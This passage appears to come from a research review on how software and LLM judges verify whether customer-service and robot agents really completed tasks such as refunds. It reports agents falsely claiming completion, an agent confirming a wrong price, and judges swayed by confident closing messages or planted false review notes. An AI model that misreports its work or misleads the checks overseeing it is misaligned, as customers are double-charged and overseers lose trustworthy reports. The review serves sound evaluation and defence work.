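Comparing every field matters because a record can exist and still be incomplete. Mansoor and colleagues' check for an invoice, for example, requires the right invoice number and amount as well as a row in the database. In *AI Concierge Services* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis notes that a customer who asks for a refundable beachfront room for four may expect the confirmed booking to have all of those features. It suggests that providers make clear what is a recommendation, what is an estimate and what is confirmed.

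"Pending" and "absent" are the hardest results to tell apart because a query can return the same response for both. Expedia's guide to booking requests says that a "not found" error may mean either that the booking failed or that it is still in progress. It advises sending the booking again with the same reference. If the original is still going through, Expedia replies that a booking with that reference already exists. Expedia's page on common errors treats "not found" as proof that no booking exists, provided the details are right and 90 seconds have passed. The guide's more cautious reading is better because a retry with the same reference is safe whether the original failed or is still in progress.

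Expedia reports that 98% of bookings can finish within 30 seconds, but some take minutes. It suggests querying three times in the first 90 seconds and continuing for 30 minutes before calling support. For hotel bookings, ZentrumHub's *Booking Details API* recommends querying every 10–15 seconds for five minutes before showing the traveller an error. A supplier may still complete a booking after a timeout, which ZentrumHub calls a "ghost booking". A traveller who reads "booking failed" may then book again and end up with two rooms.

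Mansoor and colleagues also let their check return "unknown", but their published procedure returns "failure" once its retries run out, even if the last check was inconclusive. In that case, a live system should keep the result as "unknown" and pass the case to a person.

### When the records mislead

Many services answer queries from copies of their database, which can lag behind the original. In Li's tests, agents that checked the records after a lost reply caused a duplicate 13.4% of the time when the records lagged, and 0.8% of the time when they were up to date. Across all the faults where an action had taken effect, strong models caused duplicates 31% of the time with lagging records and 13% of the time with no records, when they usually asked a person. An airline should therefore run the query on its main database, and treat an empty result from a copy as inconclusive.

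Sometimes the system of record belongs to another company. For example, a travel agency may be able to query Duffel but not the airline. Duffel says in *We've added a new error code* that a timeout can leave an order on the airline's system "that we don't know about". A query to Duffel could then find nothing even though the customer has a ticket. The agency's AI agent can't resolve this alone, so someone has to ask the airline.

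Services can also report later events through a webhook, a message that they send to the customer company's server. Duffel sends one when a hotel booking fails after Duffel has accepted the request. A webhook can arrive after the agent's run has ended, so the company's software needs a stored record of each request. Stripe recommends that the company include its own identifier in the original request so that the software can match the webhook to that record. Stripe also requires the company to check the webhook's signature, since anyone could send a fake webhook.

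A refund takes several more steps after the airline approves it. With Duffel, the money may go first to the travel seller's balance, and the seller must then refund the customer. In that case, Duffel's record would show only that the seller has been repaid. The software should describe a refund as "received" only if the bank or card company reports that the money has arrived.

The records can also change after the check. The airline may cancel F2 an hour later, or a member of staff may move the customer again. *Post-booking management integration*, a guide from Booking.com, tells developers to retrieve an order again before any new action that depends on its status. The software should store the time of each check with its result, and the agent should run the query again when the customer next asks.

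### How strong is each kind of evidence?

This table ranks evidence of a refund from weakest (the agent's word) to strongest (a record of the money arriving).

| Evidence | What it supports | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message | The model wrote that the refund happened | The agent may never have called the tool |
| A tool call in the transcript | The agent asked for a refund | The service may not have received the request |
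| An "accepted" response | The service received the request | The refund may fail later |
| A confirmation page or email | A system produced a confirmation | It may contain errors or be out of date |
| A final success response | The service reports that it carried out the request | The request may have named the wrong card or been a duplicate |
| A fresh query of the system of record | One refund exists with the right details | The money may not have arrived |
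| A settlement record from the bank or card company | The money arrived | Someone may reverse the payment later |

A confirmation email is weaker evidence than a direct success response because it doesn't change when the booking does, and its template may be wrong. The software should use the booking number from the email to look up the booking in the live system rather than rely on the email's text.

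Companies disagree on whether developers should use a query to check that an operation succeeded. *Check the details of an order*, from the payment company Klarna, tells developers to trust the success response and not to use its order query for confirmation. Expedia instead recommends a query to "double-confirm" the result.

Klarna's advice makes sense if its responses are final and its query can lag. But a success response may never arrive, and it doesn't show whether the agent changed the wrong reservation or paid twice. In Li's test of double delivery, the service returned an ordinary success, so nothing prompted the agent to look for the extra action. The software should keep the response and compare the records too. If the response reports success but the query finds nothing, the software should wait and query again without resending the refund.

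### When to reverse an action or hand over

If the flight has changed but the refund is missing, it is usually better for the software to finish the refund than to move the customer back to F1, because the old seat may be gone and each new change can fail too. *Error handling*, another Booking.com guide, lists cancellations that a service refuses because the deadline has passed and others that time out. After a timeout, the company also has to find out whether the cancellation went through. Reversing the change makes sense only if the refund is impossible, the customer no longer wants F2 without it, and F1 still has a seat.

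A duplicate refund needs a person to handle it, because recovering the money means taking $686 from the customer. Reversing a duplicate also doesn't undo the harm. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later corrects it, since "a refunded double charge was still charged".

If the outcome is still unknown when the time limit ends, the software should also hand the case to staff. It should first block the agent from trying again, or the agent and a member of staff may both issue the refund. Staff need the saved end state, the keys, the responses and the results of each query. Expedia's support team asks for similar logs, including a query made 30 minutes after the last attempt.

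Telling a model that a safety check will run can make it less careful. In one of Li's tests, GPT-6 Sol received a message that the software would check the records before any repeated call. When a request was still in progress, the model then asked a person for help in 3% of cases, down from 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The check couldn't detect a request in progress any better than the model could.

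### False confirmations in live services

In Li's simulations, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate payment. Someone reading those reports would have had no reason to look for a second payment. Comparable cases from live customer service are hard to document, because a customer who believes a false confirmation has no reason to complain at first. Banerjee describes a hypothetical agent that announces a refund without calling the refund tool.

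SmartCustomer, a review site, reports a pattern of AI assistants describing bookings as "confirmed" while they were still pending. This is the closest public evidence about bookings, but it is weak because it relies on customers' reviews and gives no booking records. A separate "pending" result would prevent this kind of error.

Better-documented cases involve false statements about prices and rules. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its agent in July 2026. A customer had received an email announcing a price of $69.50 for 24 rolls, when the company meant 48. When the customer asked about it, the agent confirmed the false price. An agent that took the email as proof would make this mistake. Software that read the subscription record could have caught it, if the record was correct.

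A company may have to pay if its agent falsely tells a customer that a task was done. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on the legal authority of chatbots, describes Moffatt v. Air Canada, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable because its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight. That chatbot misstated a rule rather than reporting an action, but a customer has at least as much reason to rely on a message that a refund has been issued.

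## Can another model judge completion from the record of a run?

Software can check whether an airline issued a refund, but some tasks leave nothing it can query, such as explaining fare rules clearly to a customer or having a robot set up a row of dominoes. For these tasks, developers often use a second model, called an LLM judge, to assess whether the agent succeeded. The simplest kind of judge reads only the record of the run, so it sees the same tool results as the agent, along with the agent's own account of them.

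### Judges that read the transcript

Advani tested five judge models on about 300 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, mainly comparing roughly 95 false successes with 105 true ones. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level, which Advani combined into one score. The table gives AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the judge received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Other judges |
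|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.58 | 0.48–0.57 |
| Transcript without the agent's closing message | 0.64 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Transcript and a checklist of things to verify | 0.58 | 0.49–0.54 |
| Only the user's requests, tool calls and results | 0.61 | 0.48–0.55 |
| Transcript and an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 0.59 | 0.46–0.54 |
| Transcript and the benchmark's own task specification | 0.63 | 0.53 |

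The other judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, though only GPT-4o and Llama also received the task specification. With so few runs, each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so the small differences between prompts mean little.

The last row is the most surprising because the specification lists the actions the agent should have taken, so the judge only had to compare them with the transcript. Missing text may partly explain the result. Advani's text version of each transcript cuts tool arguments after 200 characters and results after 300. If the judges received this version, a long reservation record could have lost the field that showed the mistake.

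Advani also ran three of the judges on AppWorld, where they saw only the names of the agent's calls, such as a request to read a shopping cart, and, in some tests, the task. The best AUROC was 0.54, but this is weaker evidence against the judges than it looks, because all 200 runs had failed and the two groups differed only in whether the agent had admitted it. A perfect judge would answer "not completed" every time with the same confidence, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

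### Do confident words mislead judges?

Advani explains this by saying that judges rely on surface signs of completion. Three judges scored failure on a scale from 0 to 1, and their average scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs that ended with a claim of success than for runs that ended with an admission of failure. But an admission is real evidence of failure, so a sensible judge would also score the two groups differently.

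Advani tested the explanation more directly by having GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. For example, a message that a refund needed manual approval became a message that it had gone through. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%). The wording therefore affects judges, but about three quarters of their verdicts stayed the same. Confident wording also can't explain why most judges did little better than guessing when they didn't see the closing message.

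AppWorld agents write no closing message. Advani suggests that judges of their runs treat a long, complex series of calls as a sign of success, but didn't test this by changing the length of a run.

### Classifiers that count words

Advani also trained classifiers that don't follow the conversation. The simplest counts words and pairs of words, gives less weight to common ones, and learns from labelled runs which of them tend to accompany false success. On tasks outside the training data, the classifiers scored 0.83–0.85 on tau2-bench and 0.92–0.95 on AppWorld, where they counted call names instead of words. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better than the word counts. The word-counting classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

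The AppWorld score has the same limitation as the judge test. The classifier learned to distinguish agents that falsely reported success from agents that admitted failure, so a score of 0.95 doesn't show that it could tell false successes from real ones.

A company could use such a classifier to choose which runs its staff should check. On tau2-bench, flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs caught 72% of the false successes, and half of the flagged runs were false alarms. The best judge caught only 13% when it flagged the same share of runs.

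These two percentages come from different sets of runs, which makes the gap look larger than it is. If f is the share of runs flagged, P the share of flagged runs that are false successes, and R the share of false successes found, then false successes make up P × f / R of the whole set. This comes to

0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72 = 7% for the classifier's set, and

0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13 = 45% for the judge's.

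When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. So even a perfect judge would have compared poorly with the classifier.

The classifier still has the higher AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common false successes are. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a judge with an AUROC of 0.64 would find about 21% of the false successes in the classifier's set. By the same calculation, the classifier would find 72% on tasks that also appeared in its training data, where its AUROC was 0.94, but only 46% on new tasks, where its AUROC was 0.83. A company should therefore expect it to find fewer than 72% when customers make new kinds of request.

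Advani's labelling also favours the classifier, because the tau2-bench labels depend on phrases in the closing message and the classifier's most important features include those phrases. Two checks suggest that it learned more than the labelling rule. Removing its 30 most important features lowered its AUROC by only 0.001, and a version that never saw the closing message scored 0.92. But both checks seem to have used tasks that also appeared in training, so the classifier could have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

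The classifier doesn't transfer well between kinds of work. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the average AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, depending on the type of classifier. Adding 100 labelled examples of false success and 100 of honest failure from the new setting raised the simplest type's AUROC to 0.83. A company would therefore need a reliable way to check outcomes before it could train a classifier to look for false successes.

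The classifier also changed its verdict on 10 of the 50 runs with rewritten closing messages. For the classifier, these changes were correct, though Advani treats them as the same weakness the judges showed. After the rewrite, the agent claims a success that didn't happen, so all 50 runs are false successes and a good classifier would have flagged every one.

### A judge that sees only the result

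Bai and colleagues got much better results in their robot tests, where GPT-6 Astra, judging with a fresh context, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. It received only the task instruction, a hint and the agent's last camera images. It rarely rejected true claims, accepting 95.4% of Claude Code's and 98.7% of Codex's.

For a judge that answers only yes or no, the AUROC is the average of the share of false claims it rejects and the share of true claims it accepts. This gives 0.83 for Claude Code's runs and 0.90 for Codex's, compared with 0.64 for the best judge on tau2-bench.

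The robot figures cover 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues left out six tasks, such as playing a tune, because their outcomes are hard to see in a final image and the judge rejected many successful runs. They left out a seventh because neither agent had completed it. The high scores therefore apply to tasks where a picture shows whether the robot succeeded.

### Evidence, task or judge?

The robot judge was a newer model than Advani's judges, had different evidence and answered a different kind of question. Other studies help separate the effects of these differences.

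The age of the model isn't the whole explanation. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on 931 smartphone runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Advani's best judge, was right 78–87% of the time, depending on the method, and 80.5% of the time with only the final screenshot. The best result was 90.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash with up to 48 screenshots per run. The runs include failures of every kind, many of which are probably easier to recognise than a false claim of success. The labellers also worked from the recorded screens, so a change that never appeared on screen could mislead both the judge and the labellers.

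Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested how the evidence a judge sees affects its verdicts by inserting single faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. In one type of fault, the agent issues a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible. The reply to the customer stays the same, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply can't detect the fault. Such a judge flagged 34–76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it wasn't detecting the faults.

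The same 14-billion-parameter model did far better when it received every step and an instruction to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. It did less well when it received every step but was told to judge only the reply, so the instruction matters as well as the evidence.

This seems to conflict with Advani's results, where going through the transcript turn by turn didn't help. But the support desk was much simpler. Correct runs followed a fixed script of six steps, and the judge's prompt included the desk's procedure and a list of fault types. The judge also did badly on the fault that most resembles a false success, in which the agent adds an invented promise to its reply. Mohammadi used four such promises. The judge caught one every time, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs.

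Tests of a judge should include correct runs for comparison, as Mohammadi's study did. A smaller judge in that study flagged 99% of faulty runs but also flagged every correct one, so it would have looked excellent if tested only on faulty runs.

How reliably a model can judge completion probably also depends on what it has to check. A fallen domino is visible in a photograph, but to judge the airline's agent, a model may have to work out which fare rule applies to the ticket. If it misreads the rule the same way the agent did, it will approve the mistake.

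### Judges that can query the environment

A judge that lacks evidence can collect it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes judges that base their verdicts on their own checks, such as retrieving a document or inspecting the state of the environment.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measured how much this helps on 516 runs. For tasks involving files, databases and office software, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state, then let the judge inspect it with tools. They scored judges by F1, which combines the share of approved runs that had succeeded and the share of successful runs that the judge approved into a number from 0 to 100.

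| Judge | All tasks, without and with tools | Database tasks, without and with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 → 72.4 | 65.5 → 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 → 77.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 |

Tools helped least on the database tasks, which most resemble an airline booking. The scores on these tasks were also low. Shi and colleagues aimed for a set in which half the runs succeeded, and on such a set a judge that approved every run would score 66.7. GPT-5-mini with tools scored hardly better than that.

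Access to the environment is only useful if the judge checks the right things. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a presentation that needs notes on every slide. GPT-5.4 responded with a request to compare all the slides and never reached a verdict, although one slide without notes would have been enough to fail the run. In the paper's system, the judge lists the conditions for success, and a second model operates the live software to test any that are still in doubt.

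With this system, GPT-5.4 agreed with the true outcome 81.9% of the time on desktop tasks, 64.0% on phone tasks and 58.5% on websites, an average of 68.1%. A model with four billion parameters averaged 69.6%. The researchers then trained the small model to choose its checks and decide when to stop. If it gave a verdict without checking the live software, it received a larger reward for being right and a larger penalty for being wrong. Training raised its average to 74.1%.

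A second model that inspects live software can also change it, for instance by clicking the wrong button. An airline should therefore give the model read-only access to its booking system.

### When a note outweighs the evidence

A judge can find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools to query databases, inspect files and run code. Across about 980 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 76.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 74.7% of the time. On the database tasks, Opus was right 74% of the time and Sonnet 70%.

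The researchers then repeated the test with a false note in the prompt saying that an expert had already reviewed the run. The expert's supposed verdict was always the opposite of the judge's earlier one. Opus reversed 38% of its correct verdicts, and Sonnet reversed 11%. In one run, the agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, then failed the run because of the expert's supposed verdict.

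An agent's closing message resembles such a note because it also gives the judge a verdict in advance. When Brown and colleagues placed the note in the middle of the transcript as a message from the agent, it had about half the effect. The judges were also harder to persuade that failed work had succeeded than that successful work had failed. On the database tasks, a false claim of success overturned 34% of correct verdicts, while a false claim of failure overturned 61%.

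In a separate test with Sonnet as the judge, adding an instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%. But it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. If a company can't be sure that earlier reviews are accurate, it is simpler to leave them out of the prompt, along with the agent's closing message, unless the judge has to check that message.

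### Has the gap closed?

Newer judges do better than Advani's on some tasks, but they are still less accurate than a direct state check. The clearest test would give a current judge both Advani's false successes and access to the airline's database, but none of these studies did that. The database tasks that Brown and colleagues used come closest, and on those Opus 4.7 was wrong about a quarter of the time even though it could query the database. Those tasks come with scripts that check the outcome, and where such a script exists, it is more reliable than a judge.

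Where a script can't check the task, a judge can still be useful if someone reviews the claims it rejects. Suppose that 7% of an agent's claims of success are false, and that the judge performs as well as the robot judge did on Claude Code's runs. Out of 1,000 claims, it would catch 49 of the 70 false ones and wrongly reject 43 of the 930 true ones. Nearly half of its rejections would be mistaken. If the harness responded to each rejection by telling the agent to try again, some customers who had already received a refund would get a second one.
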